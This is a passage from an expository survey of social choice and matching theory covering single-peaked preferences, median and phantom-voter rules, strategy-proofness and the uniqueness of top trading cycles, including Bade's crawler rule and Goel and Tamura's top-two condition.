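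In Kurashita's version of the crawler, the organiser asks where an owner's favourite remaining house lies. The two versions always agree on single-peaked reports, and owner 1's lie no longer works in this one. But it can still harm an honest owner whose preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose that owner 1 really does rank the houses 3 1 2, that owner 2 wants house 1 and that owner 3 wants to stay. The crawler gives house 1 to owner 2 and moves owner 1 up to house 2, which she ranks last. With single-peaked preferences the move would have been harmless, because an owner who wants a larger house prefers each house on the way to it to the one before.

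No rewording can completely solve the problem, because top trading cycles is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms when every ranking is allowed. A version of the crawler that accepted every ranking would still differ from top trading cycles at some single-peaked profiles, so it would violate at least one of the axioms.

The organiser can ensure that every reported ranking is single-peaked by designing the form to ask for a favourite object and then repeatedly offer a choice between the nearest unranked object on the left and the nearest on the right. But people whose real preferences don't fit the order cannot report them on such a form, and strategy-proofness on the single-peaked domain does not cover them. Top trading cycles avoids this problem because it needs no order and no restriction on reports.

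### How common are single-peaked preferences?

If people ranked objects at random, a shared order would be very unlikely. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, calculate the chance that a profile fits at least one order when all rankings are equally likely and people choose independently. For three objects, we can find it from the rule that some object must never be last. A given object avoids last place in all $n$ rankings with probability $(2/3)^n$. Adding this up for the three objects counts the profiles in which everyone ranks the same object last twice, so we subtract those once:

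$$3\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n - 3\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^n.$$

The chance is 38 per cent for five people and 5 per cent for ten.

For more objects, there is a simple upper bound. A random ranking fits a given order with probability $2^{m-1}/m!$, and there are $m!/2$ orders if we don't count reverses separately. The chance that at least one order fits all $n$ rankings is therefore at most

$$\frac{m!}{2}\left(\frac{2^{m-1}}{m!}\right)^n.$$

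The probability that randomly drawn rankings are single-peaked is less than 0.26 per cent for five people and five objects, and below $6 \times 10^{-33}$ for ten people and ten objects. Lackner and Lackner conclude that even a very small set of real rankings is unlikely to be single-peaked by accident.

Real people don't rank at random, and similar rankings are more likely to share an order. Lackner and Lackner also study Colin Mallows's model, in which everyone's ranking varies around one reference ranking. A ranking's probability is multiplied by $\phi$ for each pair of objects it orders differently from the reference. When $\phi$ is 0.05, fifty people's rankings of five objects are single-peaked with a probability of at least 49 per cent. But the estimates of $\phi$ they cite from real data range from 0.7 to almost 1, and at those values people disagree far too much for their rankings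 to be single-peaked with any noticeable probability.

For allocation, the Mallows model describes the less interesting way to get a shared order. Its rankings are single-peaked on one order because people nearly agree, so most of them want the same object and there is little to gain from trade. In the examples of shifts and parking spaces, people may have quite different favourites, but their rankings are still single-peaked because they all place the objects along the same line.

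Actual data offer little support for exact single-peakedness. Elkind and colleagues, citing a 2017 work by Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh, report that none of the profiles of strict rankings in PrefLib, a widely used library of preference data, is single-peaked. This is weaker evidence against the assumption than it seems, because one confused or unusual person can keep a profile of thousands from being single-peaked. It also doesn't show how people rank shifts or parking spaces in particular.

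We learn more by asking how many people or objects we would have to leave out to make a profile single-peaked. If the order of the objects is known, finding the fewest people to remove is trivial, since we remove everyone whose ranking doesn't fit. If the order is unknown, this problem is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding the fewest objects to remove is much easier and takes time proportional to $m^3n$.

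Preferences are most likely not to be single-peaked when the objects differ in more than one respect. Elkind and colleagues imagine a city that asks residents to rank plans for a library on Main Street, with several designs for each site. Most people want the library near their home, so their preferences over sites may well be single-peaked, but their preferences over designs depend on taste and probably aren't. The same problem arises with houses, since a family with an ideal size may still prefer a house two sizes too large because it has a garden. Assuming single-peaked preferences is easier to defend for parking spaces along one street or for shifts with the same pay and duties.

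To check whether people's preferences are single-peaked, an organiser needs a separate survey that lets them rank the objects freely and does not affect who gets what. A form that accepts only single-peaked rankings cannot test this, because every ranking reported on it will be single-peaked.

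## What becomes possible when a group chooses one object for everyone?

Each resident can get a different parking space on the line, but sometimes a group has to share a single object, as when a street gets one bus stop or a team meets on one date. The people are then voters, and the rule selects one object for each profile instead of an allocation. Economists first used single-peakedness to avoid an impossibility in this setting. Bade notes its long history in group choice theory and calls it a novel assumption in matching theory.

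### Dictatorship and majority cycles

Majority voting between two objects is strategy-proof, because a voter who votes against her own preference can only help the object she likes less. With three or more objects, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. If voters may report any strict ranking, the rule does not use chance, and at least three objects can each win at some profile, then every strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship. This means that one particular voter always gets her favourite among the objects that can win, whatever the others report.

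Gibbard proved the theorem in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), confirming an earlier conjecture that no voting system can rule out strategic voting. Mark Satterthwaite published his version in 1975. The axioms are compatible, since a dictatorship is strategy-proof and, if every object can win, also efficient, but few committees would accept one. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) concludes from the theorem that a strategy-proof rule under which every object can win cannot be anonymous, meaning that it cannot ignore who cast which vote.

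Majority voting shows how the trouble arises. Three voters rank three sites as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | b | c |
| Voter 2 | b | c | a |
| Voter 3 | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer $a$ to $b$, voters 1 and 2 prefer $b$ to $c$, and voters 2 and 3 prefer $c$ to $a$. So each site loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

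Suppose that a rule selects the majority winner whenever some object beats all the others. It must still select an object, say $a$, when there is a cycle. Voter 2, who ranks $a$ last, can then report $c\,b\,a$. Two of the three ballots now rank $c$ first, so $c$ wins, which voter 2 prefers to $a$. If the rule selects $b$ in the cycle, voter 3 can gain in the same way, and if it selects $c$, voter 1 can. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that cycles are rare in real elections. This makes the problem less worrying in practice, but a rule is strategy-proof only if no voter can gain by lying at any profile.

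### The median peak

If preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majorities cannot form a cycle. Suppose that $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, with the objects named so that $b$ is in the middle of the line. More than half of the voters prefer $a$ to $b$, and more than half prefer $c$ to $a$, so at least one voter ranks $c$ above $a$ and $a$ above $b$. The middle object is then her worst of the three, which single-peakedness rules out.

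Duncan Black's 1948 result also identifies the winner as the median peak, the middle one when the voters' peaks are ordered along the line. With an odd number of voters, this object beats every other object by majority.

For example, five residents choose among five sites for a bus stop, numbered from one end of the street to the other. A's peak is site 1, B's and C's are site 2, D's is site 4 and E's is site 5, so the median peak is site 2. In a vote against site 1, site 2 gets the votes of B, C, D and E, because it is their peak or lies between their peak and site 1. In a vote against site 3, 4 or 5, it gets the votes of A, B and C for the same reason. The median wins such votes in general because more than half of the peaks are at or before it and more than half are at or after it.

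The organiser needs to know only each voter's peak, because the median does not depend on how a voter compares objects on opposite sides of her peak. If site 2 proves unusable, the rankings of the remaining sites are still single-peaked, and the median of the new peaks wins. Removing each winner in turn produces a complete majority ranking. Elkind and colleagues show that this ranking is also single-peaked, although it may not match any voter's own.

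An even number of voters can have two different middle peaks. Neither these peaks nor any object between them loses a majority vote to another object. Black gave one person the power to break such ties. Always choosing the lower of the two middle peaks also breaks them.

### Why lying does not help

To see what a resident can achieve by lying about her peak, hold the other four reports fixed:

| Resident | Own peak | Other peaks | Sites the resident can bring about |
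|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| B or C | 2 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| D | 4 | 1, 2, 2, 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 2 |

A would like the stop to move from site 2 to site 1, but her true report already counts on that side. Reporting 2 would change nothing. Reporting 3 would move the stop to 3, and reporting 4 or 5 would move it to 4, both farther from her peak. B and C already have their favourite site and would lose it by reporting 3, 4 or 5. D and E would like the stop to move to the right, but neither can move it by changing their report. If B's peak were 1 instead of 2, D could move the stop by reporting 1, but only from site 2 to site 1, away from D's peak.

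The proof for any odd number of voters follows the table. Let $l$ and $h$ be the two middle peaks among the other voters, with $l \le h$. A voter who reports $r$ then gets

$$\text{median}(l, r, h),$$

which is $r$ itself if $r$ lies between $l$ and $h$, and otherwise the nearer of the two. She can therefore bring about exactly the objects from $l$ to $h$. If she reports her true peak, she gets it when it lies in this stretch, and otherwise the end of the stretch on her side. With single-peaked preferences, that is the best object in the stretch, so no lie can do better. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, builds on the same fact, that a voter's best object in a stretch is the median of its two ends and her peak.

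Groups cannot profit either. To move the stop to site 1, two of B, C, D and E would have to join A, and both would lose. To move it to the right, A, B or C would have to join D and E, and whoever joined them would lose.

The proof fails if a voter's preferences are not single-peaked. If A ranked the sites 1 4 5 3 2, she could report 4 and get her second choice instead of her last. Such a lie can backfire if she misjudges the other votes. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) studies how much a voter has to know about the others to manipulate median rules safely.

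Voters can manipulate a rule that uses the average of the peaks instead of the median, even when their preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the organiser rounds the average down to a whole number. The true peaks average 2.8, which gives site 2. If D reports 5 instead of 4, the average rises to 3 and the stop moves to site 3, which D prefers. B can undo this by reporting 1 instead of 2. Exaggerating works because the average depends on how far out each report lies, whereas the median depends only on which side of it each report falls.

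### Moulin's fixed ballots

The median is not the only way out of dictatorship. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences. The organiser adds fixed ballots to those of the voters and takes the median of them all. With $n$ voters whose peaks are $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the rule selects

$$\text{median}(p_1, \dots, p_n, \alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{n-1}),$$

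where the organiser chooses the objects $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{n-1}$ before anyone votes. The fixed ballots are often called phantom voters.

With five residents there are four fixed ballots. Suppose the street already has a stop at site 3 and the organiser places all four there. The nine ballots in order are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, so the outcome is the fifth, site 3. The stop stays where it is as long as there are peaks on both sides of it. If all the peaks are on one side, the stop moves to the nearest of them. The rule is strategy-proof and efficient, but it can overrule a majority. In this example, A, B and C all prefer site 2 to site 3.

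*Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) notes that putting two fixed ballots at each end of the street gives the ordinary median. Putting all four at site 1 selects the lowest peak, and putting all four at site 5 selects the highest.

The number of fixed ballots follows from efficiency, strategy-proofness and anonymity. Under an efficient and strategy-proof rule, once the other reports are fixed, the winner is the voter's best object in some stretch of the line. The ends of that stretch are the objects that win when she reports the left end of the line and when she reports the right end. These two outcomes therefore determine the outcome for any other report. Applying this to each voter in turn shows that the whole rule is determined by its outcomes when everyone reports an end of the line. Since the rule is anonymous, only the number of voters at each end matters. The fixed ballot $\alpha_i$,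 counting from the left, is the object that wins when $i$ voters report the right end and the rest report the left. Efficiency settles the two cases in which everyone agrees, which leaves $n-1$ outcomes to choose.

With single-peaked preferences, an object is efficient exactly when it lies between the lowest and the highest peak. Weymark explains that if a rule depends only on the peaks and need not be efficient, the organiser can choose $n+1$ fixed ballots. Six fixed ballots at site 3 would outnumber five residents' ballots, so the stop would stay at site 3 even if everyone wanted site 5. Nobody could gain by lying, but the rule would be inefficient. Efficiency requires one of the $n+1$ fixed ballots at each end of the line, where the two cancel out, and the organiser can place the other $n-1$ anywhere.

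Spacing the fixed ballots evenly brings the rule close to the average. Suppose the stop can be anywhere between positions 1 and 5, and the fixed ballots are 1.8, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.2. If three residents want position 1 and two want position 5, the rule selects 2.6, the exact average. With the original peaks of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, it also selects 2.6, close to their average of 2.8.

The average also gives this result if everyone exaggerates. A, B and C all report 1, D and E report 5, and the average is 2.6. Nobody can then get a result they prefer by changing their report, because the residents who want a lower number already report the lowest and those who want a higher one already report the highest. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) matches Moulin's rules with the "active expertise" mechanisms of a Russian school of control theory. Members of that school and Western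 economists did not at first cite each other.

Rules that are not anonymous need more parameters. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) gives the general form as

$$\min_{S} \max\Big\{\max_{j \in S} p_j,\ \beta_S\Big\},$$

where $S$ runs through all sets of voters, including the empty set, for which only $\beta_\varnothing$ counts. Here $\beta_S$ is the object that wins when the members of $S$ report the left end and everyone else reports the right end. Adding members to $S$ may not move $\beta_S$ to the right. Five voters form 32 such sets. Dictatorship is still possible: let $\beta_S$ be the left end if the dictator belongs to $S$ and the right end if not. Single-peakedness doesn't exclude it, but many other rules are now available.

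### How much depends on the line

Bhattacharya and Pramanik prove a converse. If each object is at the top of some permitted ranking, the lowest-peak and highest-peak rules are both strategy-proof only when the domain is single-peaked along the given line. Suppose a permitted ranking has peak $t$ but puts $a$ above $b$, although $b$ lies between $a$ and $t$. If $a$ is to the left of $b$ and all the other voters report $b$ as their peak, then under the lowest-peak rule a voter with this ranking gets $b$ by reporting honestly and $a$, which she prefers, by reporting $a$ as her peak. If $a$ is to the right of $b$, the highest-peak rule can be manipulated in the same way.

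Even a small departure from single-peakedness can give one voter far more power than the others. *Restricted probabilistic fixed ballot rules and hybrid domains* (Chatterji, Roy and colleagues, 2020) studies domains in which voters may rank a middle stretch of the line in any order but the rest of the line keeps its single-peaked structure. The paper gives the example of political candidates who are to the left on some issues and to the right on others. Its theorem covers rules that may use lotteries. For rules without chance that always choose a unanimous favourite, the theorem implies that if the middle stretch contains at least three objects, one voter gets her favourite whenever it lies in that stretch, whatever the others report. The other voters can affect the choice only when her favourite lies outside it.

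Single-dipped preferences, such as those of residents who want a factory far from their homes, allow much less. Elkind and colleagues report that every strategy-proof rule on this domain has at most two possible outcomes, one at each end of the line. Residents can vote on which end gets the factory, but the rule cannot place it in between.

### A proof that voters may not see

Voters can't gain by misreporting their preferences under median voting, but they may need the proof to see this. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, show that with three or more voters, no procedure makes the median obviously strategy-proof. A procedure is obviously strategy-proof if, whenever a voter chooses, the worst outcome of truthful play is at least as good for that voter as the best outcome of deviating.

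The reason is that whoever makes the first real choice cannot settle the outcome alone. Suppose A goes first and truthfully says she wants site 1. If the other four all want site 5, the stop goes there, which is her worst outcome. If she lies and the other four all want site 1, she gets her favourite. The worst she can get by being honest is therefore worse than the best she can get by lying. Asking the residents in a different order or in smaller steps doesn't change this.

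The lowest-peak rule avoids this problem. The organiser starts at site 1 and asks each resident in turn whether to stop there, then moves to site 2, and so on until someone says yes. A resident whose peak is site 4 can safely say no at site 2. If she plans to say yes at site 4, the outcome will be site 2, 3 or 4, none of which is worse for her than site 2. But in the example the rule selects site 1, although four of the five residents prefer site 2.

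Bade and Gonczarowski find that all the obviously strategy-proof rules that respect a unanimous favourite are variations on what they call dictatorship with safeguards against extremism. One voter chooses freely within a central stretch of the line and needs the consent of certain others to go beyond it. The lowest-peak and highest-peak rules are extreme cases. (When the objects are separate points, the voters may also settle a choice between two neighbouring objects by a further procedure.)

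### When people can receive different objects

Private assignment escapes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem even if people may rank the objects in any order. The theorem requires that agents be able to rank the outcomes in any order, and in private assignment the outcomes are whole allocations. With three houses and three owners, there are six allocations, which have 720 strict rankings. But each owner gets any given house in two of the six allocations and is indifferent between those two, so an owner can rank the allocations in only six ways, one for each ranking of the houses. Bade and Gonczarowski therefore count house matching and single-peakedness as separate ways to escape the theorem.

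Top trading cycles and serial dictatorship both use this approach. Despite its name, serial dictatorship is not a dictatorship in the theorem's sense, because the first agent in the queue takes one object and has no say in who gets the others.

The two problems also differ in when people's wishes conflict. If all five residents want the bus stop at site 2, any efficient rule puts it there, but if they all want parking space 2, four of them will have to park somewhere else.

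## Why is top trading cycles the only rule when every ranking is allowed?

Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that on the unrestricted domain, where every ranking is allowed, top trading cycles (TTC) is the only rule that is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof.

The theorem needs all of its axioms. Leaving all owners where they are is individually rational and strategy-proof, but inefficient. A queue is efficient and strategy-proof, but can leave an owner worse off than before. The market with three houses shows why an owner can sometimes gain by lying under any other efficient and individually rational rule than TTC. Owner 1 ranks the houses 3 2 1, and owners 2 and 3 both rank them 1 2 3. TTC lets owners 1 and 3 swap. The only other efficient and individually rational allocation gives house 3 to owner 1, house 1 to owner 2 and house 2 to owner 3.

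Suppose that a rule selects this other allocation at this profile and agrees with TTC at the remaining 215. It is still efficient and individually rational everywhere. But owner 3, who gets her second choice, can report 1 3 2 instead of 1 2 3. The rule agrees with TTC at the resulting profile, so she gets house 1. In effect, she falsely claims that she will trade only for house 1, and the proof of Ma's theorem relies on reports of this kind.

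### Bade's proof

Bade gives a short proof that combines ideas from earlier proofs by Lars-Gunnar Svensson and Jay Sethuraman. An owner's ranking is "picky" about a house if that house comes first and her own comes second, so that she would refuse all the others.

Take any rule that satisfies the three axioms, and suppose that owners 1 and 3 want each other's houses most. Owner 2 may report anything. The argument starts from picky reports and works back to the true ones, which are in the last row:

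| Owner 1 reports | Owner 3 reports | Why they must swap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 1 2 | 1 3 2 | Both refuse house 2, so they either swap or stay. Staying is inefficient. |
| 3 2 1 | 1 3 2 | Owner 1 could get house 3 by reporting 3 1 2, so she must get it here too. Owner 3 has then lost her own house and refuses house 2, so she gets house 1. |
| 3 1 2 | 1 2 3 | The same argument applies with the two owners exchanged. |
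| 3 2 1 | 1 2 3 | Each could get her favourite by switching to her picky report, so both must get it. |

The same steps work for a cycle of any length that forms in the first round of TTC. Suppose everyone in the cycle is picky about the house she points to. By individual rationality, each gets either that house or her own. If one of them keeps her own house, the owner who points to it must also keep hers, and so on around the cycle. So either all of them trade or none do, and efficiency requires that they all trade.

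The owners in the cycle now return to their true rankings one at a time. An owner who has switched must still get her favourite, because otherwise she could get it by going back to the picky report. The owner whose house she takes can't keep it. If that owner is still picky, the only other house she accepts is the one she points to, so she gets that house, and the trade continues around the cycle.

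This argument holds whatever the owners outside the cycle report. We can therefore remove the cycle's owners and their houses and treat the rest as a smaller market, in which the rule still satisfies the three axioms. Repeating the argument for each subsequent cycle until nobody is left shows that the rule is TTC.

### The step that fails on a line

If preferences are single-peaked by size, nobody can rank house 2 last. This rules out the picky reports 3 1 2 and 1 3 2, which removes the first three rows of the table and the reasons for the fourth. In a larger market, an owner of the smallest house who wants the largest can't rank her own house second, because she must rank all the houses in between above it.

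The second choice in a single-peaked ranking is always next to the peak, so an owner can rank another house first and their own second only if the two houses are neighbours. If everyone in a cycle wants a neighbouring house, the cycle must be a swap between two neighbours, because the owner of the smallest house in the cycle must want the next larger one, and only the owner of that house can want the smallest. Bade's proof still works for these swaps and for owners who want to keep their own houses, including in later rounds, when owners become neighbours because the houses between theirs have gone. It does not cover longer cycles or swaps between owners who are farther apart.

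Here the theorem itself fails, as well as its proof. The rule described above, which differs from TTC at only one of the 64 profiles, satisfies all three axioms. At that profile, owner 3 can no longer report 1 3 2, and her three other permitted rankings would get her house 2 or house 3, so she can't do better than house 2. Owners 1 and 2 already have their favourites. Checking each owner's other three rankings confirms that no one can gain by lying at another profile to reach this one.

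Exactly four rules satisfy the axioms. The mirror-image profile, in which owners 1 and 2 rank the houses 3 2 1 and owner 3 ranks them 1 2 3, leaves the same kind of choice. TTC again swaps owners 1 and 3, while the alternative gives house 2 to owner 1, house 3 to owner 2 and house 1 to owner 3. At the other 62 profiles the axioms force the TTC outcome. Bade's argument covers swaps between neighbours, efficiency requires any three-way trade that gives everyone a favourite, and if owner 2 wants to keep their own house, owners 1 and 3 must swap whenever both would gain. The choices at the two open profiles are independent, which gives the four rules. They include TTC and the crawler, which selects the alternative at both profiles.

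### Weaker axioms, same rule

On the unrestricted domain, Ma's theorem still holds when efficiency is replaced by a much weaker condition. Ekici requires only pair efficiency, which means that no two agents would both gain by swapping their assigned objects. To show how weak this condition is, he places objects around a circle and gives each agent a different favourite, with the other objects getting worse clockwise from it. The only efficient allocation gives every agent their favourite, but with seven agents, more than 128 allocations are pair-efficient. One of them gives every agent their second choice, and although all seven could gain by trading together, no two of them could both gain by swapping.

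Ekici's case for the weaker axiom is partly practical. An inefficient allocation can last because people may never notice or manage to organise a trade among seven of them, but two neighbours who want each other's houses will probably find out that they can swap.

With only pair efficiency, the opening step of Bade's proof fails for cycles of three or more. Suppose that owners 1, 2 and 3 want houses 2, 3 and 1, and that each ranks her own house second. If all of them stay, no two want to swap with each other, so pair efficiency has nothing against it. Ekici and Sethuraman later found a short way around this, which Goel and Tamura describe. Let owner 1 report 2 3 1 while the others remain picky:

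- If she kept house 1, owner 3 would have to keep house 3, and both would gain by swapping.
- If she got house 3, owner 2 would have to keep house 2, and both would gain by swapping.

So she gets house 2. By strategy-proofness, she must also get it when she reports 2 1 3, and individual rationality then forces the rest of the cycle to trade. In a longer cycle, owner 1 lists the houses in cycle order, ending with her own.

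One can also replace efficiency with a condition on what owners could do with their endowments. In *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, Ekici and Yenmez (2026) call an allocation pair rational if no two owners could exchange their original houses so that one would be better off and the other no worse off. TTC is the only strategy-proof and individually rational rule that always meets this condition. In the example with three houses, the alternative to TTC is pair-efficient because owners 1 and 2 have their favourites and won't swap. But it is not pair rational, because if owners 1 and 3 had exchanged endowments, owner 1 would still get house 3 and owner 3 would get her favourite.

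Their main theorem assumes still less. Besides strategy-proofness, it needs only three conditions:

- an owner who likes her own house best keeps it;
- two owners who like each other's houses best swap;
- if an owner's second choice belongs to someone who likes her house best, she gets her first choice or the two of them swap.

Kidney exchanges often limit the size of trades because all the operations in a cycle have to be coordinated. One consequence of this uniqueness is that no strategy-proof rule meets these conditions on the unrestricted domain if the organiser caps cycles below the number of owners. The result assumes strict rankings, so it doesn't apply if patients are indifferent among compatible kidneys.

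Strategy-proofness can also be replaced. Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026), in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*, start with a weak condition from Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill, under which lying cannot improve either the best or the worst outcome an agent could face. Every individually rational and pair-efficient rule satisfies this condition on both the single-peaked and unrestricted domains, so it is too weak to single out TTC. Extending the condition to lies by groups makes TTC the only rule again on the unrestricted domain.

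### Why single-dipped preferences are different

The single-dipped domain consists of the single-peaked rankings in reverse. With three houses, each domain has four rankings and 64 profiles, but the single-dipped domain has the picky reports 3 1 2 and 1 3 2 in place of 2 1 3 and 2 3 1.

Yuki Tamura proved in *Object reallocation problems with single-dipped preferences* that Ma's theorem holds on this domain. Hu and Zhang (2024) did the same for Ekici's version in *Characterization of Top Trading Cycles with single-dipped preferences*. Their proof assumed without argument that when agents in a later cycle change their reports, those who trade earlier still get the same objects. Fujinaka and Wakayama (2024) filled this gap in *Reallocation-proofness in object reallocation problems with single-dipped preferences*, so the theorem holds.

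Everyone's favourite among the remaining houses is at one end of the line, so only the owners of the two end houses can be in a cycle. Either an end owner keeps her own house or the two swap. An end owner who wants to swap can always make a picky report, because a ranking may put the two end houses first and second in either order.

In *Pair rationality and top trading cycles on single-peaked and single-dipped domains*, Ekici and Yenmez (2026) use this to show that individual rationality and pair rationality determine the TTC outcome without strategy-proofness. If the owner of an end house likes her own house best, individual rationality requires that she keep it. If the two end owners like each other's houses best, pair rationality requires them to swap. Once the owners in either case have left with their houses, the same reasoning applies to the owners of the houses now at the ends.

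This shortcut isn't available under single-peaked preferences, even if the rule must also be strategy-proof. Ekici and Yenmez construct a rule that differs from TTC only when three owners would trade in a cycle. Suppose that owners 1, 2 and 3 rank the houses, from best to worst, 2 3 1, 3 2 1 and 1 2 3. TTC gives each owner her favourite. The new rule has owners 1 and 3 swap and leaves owner 2 with her own house, so only owner 3 gets her favourite. This rule is inefficient, but it is strategy-proof, individually rational and pair rational, so these three properties no longer single out TTC on the single-peaked domain.

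The single-dipped result also extends beyond a line. If the houses are on a road network that branches but has no loops, and each person prefers houses farther from their worst location along any road leading away from it, then everyone's favourite house is at a dead end. Fujinaka and Wakayama show that TTC remains the only individually rational, pair-efficient and strategy-proof rule. Trading cycles on such a network can include more than two owners, but no more than the number of dead ends.

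### The exact boundary

Goel and Tamura show that TTC is the only efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof rule exactly when the domain satisfies what they call the top-two condition. The condition applies to every subset of the objects. If two objects can each come first within a subset, then some permitted ranking must put one first and the other second within that subset, and another must put them in the opposite order. The result also holds with pair efficiency in place of efficiency.

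The single-peaked domain fails the condition when there are three or more objects. Houses 1 and 3 can each come first, but no permitted ranking puts house 1 first and house 3 second. The single-dipped domain satisfies the condition because only the two ends of a subset can come first in that subset, and they can be its top two in either order.

The condition has to cover subsets of the houses because houses leave during TTC and the proof must work with those that remain. The proof also uses picky reports, in which an owner ranks the house she points to first and her own second. Both houses are in the cycle, so each is someone's favorite among the remaining houses, and the condition therefore guarantees that the owner can make this report.

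With pair efficiency, the proof by Ekici and Sethuraman asks for more, since owner 1 has to list all the houses in the cycle in a given order. Goel and Tamura need only her top two places. Suppose that four owners form a cycle in which owner 1 wants house 2, owner 2 wants house 3, owner 3 wants house 4 and owner 4 wants house 1, and that owners 2, 3 and 4 are picky:

1. Owner 1 reports house 4 first and house 1 second. She and owner 4 now want each other's houses, so pair efficiency gives her house 4.
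2. She reports house 3 first and house 4 second. She could get house 4 with her previous report, so she must get one of the two. If she got house 4, owner 3 would be left with house 3 and both would gain by swapping. So she gets house 3.
3. She reports house 2 first and house 3 second, and gets house 2 for the same reason.

Strategy-proofness then gives her house 2 when she makes her picky report, and the whole cycle trades.

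With three houses, it is easy to compare domains:

| Permitted rankings | Number | Is TTC the only rule? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | Yes |
| All except 1 3 2 | 5 | No |
| Single-peaked: all except 1 3 2 and 3 1 2 | 4 | No |
| Single-dipped: all except 2 1 3 and 2 3 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Only 1 2 3 | 1 | Yes |

So we can learn little about whether a restriction allows new rules by counting the rankings it removes. Forbidding 1 3 2 is enough, because an owner of house 3 may still want house 1 most but can't make the picky report. The single-dipped domain forbids twice as many rankings but allows no new rules. The proof needs 2 1 3 only when the owner of house 1 wants house 2 most, which never happens on this domain. A smaller domain allows new rules only if it removes reports that the uniqueness proof uses and keeps the situations in which the proof needs them.

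A small restriction has the same effect with more objects. Of the 3,628,800 rankings of ten objects, 40,320, or about 1.1 per cent, put one particular object first and another particular object second. Forbidding only these rankings is enough to make TTC no longer the only rule, but forbidding any smaller number is not.

Goel and Tamura also classify some domains that nobody had studied for trade. In kidney exchange, for example, it may be reasonable to assume that everyone prefers a younger donor's kidney to an otherwise similar older one. TTC remains the only rule however many such comparisons everyone agrees on. But other rules exist when four or more time slots lie around a circle and each person ranks them by going around it in one direction from a favourite, because the slot opposite the favourite can't come second.

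### Building a rival rule

To prove the other half of their theorem, Goel and Tamura construct a new rule for every domain that fails the condition. Suppose that houses $a$ and $b$ can each come first, but no permitted ranking puts $b$ first and $a$ second. Ann owns $a$ and wants $b$ most, while Bob owns $b$ and wants $a$ most. TTC lets them swap. The new rule looks for a longer trade:

1. Ann gets her second choice, which must belong to a third owner because she can't rank $a$ second.
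2. That owner gets her favourite among all the houses except $a$. The owner of that house does the same, and so on, until someone takes $b$.
3. Bob gets $a$, and everyone outside this trade uses TTC among themselves.

The rule makes the longer trade only if no group of the other owners could trade among themselves so that each gets their favourite object other than $a$. This guarantees that the chain in step 2 reaches $b$ instead of looping. At all other profiles the rule follows TTC.

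Ann loses from the change, so she has the most obvious motive to lie. But lying can't help her, because the other owners' reports determine whether a longer trade is possible, and when it is, she gets her best house apart from $b$ whatever she reports. If every ranking were allowed, she could report $b$ first and her own house second. By the argument in Bade's proof, any rule that satisfies all three axioms would then have to give her $b$, and so would also have to give it to her when she tells the truth. The single-peaked domain excludes this report, so the argument doesn't apply to the new rule.

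Nobody else can gain by lying either. Bob gets the same house as under TTC at every profile. The owners in the chain get their best house apart from $a$, which Bob always takes. The owners outside the chain can't join it by changing their reports, and under TTC they have no reason to lie about the remaining houses.

With three houses ordered by size, let $a$ be house 3 and $b$ be house 1. The longer trade is then possible only when owner 1 reports 3 2 1 and the others report 1 2 3. The construction therefore gives the rule that departs from TTC at that profile. Swapping $a$ and $b$ gives the rule that departs from TTC at the mirror-image profile.

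Sometimes the condition fails only within a subset of the houses. Goel and Tamura then choose a subset that they can't enlarge without restoring the condition, and use the new rule for its owners when everyone else prefers their own house to every house in it. Otherwise they use TTC. The reports of the people outside the subset determine which rule applies, but those people get their TTC outcome either way, so they have no reason to lie.

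All this assumes that every agent has the same permitted rankings. If the restrictions differ from person to person, Ma's theorem can hold while Ekici's fails. Suppose owner 1 must rank houses 1 and 2 as her top two, owner 2 houses 2 and 3, and owner 3 houses 3 and 1, in either order. They can make all the picky reports that Ma's theorem requires. But no two of them can both prefer the other's house to their own, so a rule that forbids all trade is pair-efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof. This rule leaves everyone in place even when a three-way trade would give all of them their favourites.

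When everyone faces the same restriction, a rival rule can have advantages over TTC. Goel and Tamura describe a profile with a hundred agents in which ninety-eight prefer another allocation to the TTC outcome and only one would lose from the change. Their new rule selects that allocation if the domain excludes just the rankings in which the losing agent puts the object she gets from TTC first and her own object second.

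## How does the second trading rule, the crawler, work?

Goel and Tamura's rival rules follow top trading cycles (TTC) at most profiles and depart from it only where the domain leaves room. Bade built the crawler from a different procedure, in which nobody points at anyone. The organiser walks along the line of houses from the smallest to the largest and repeats these steps:

1. Ask the owner in the smallest remaining house whether she prefers the next larger remaining house to the one she is in. If she does, go on to the next owner and ask the same question.
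2. Stop at the first owner who says no, or at the owner in the largest house if everyone before has said yes. This owner takes the best remaining house and leaves with it.
3. If that house is smaller than the one she was in, its occupant and everyone between it and her old house move up to the next larger remaining house.
4. Return to the smallest remaining house and start again.

In symbols, let $h_j$ be the house that owner $j$ occupies. If owner $i$ leaves with house $x$, then every owner $j$ with

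$$x \le h_j < h_i$$

moves to the smallest remaining house above $h_j$, and everyone else stays. These small moves give the rule its name. Exactly one owner leaves in each round, so the procedure takes $n$ rounds.

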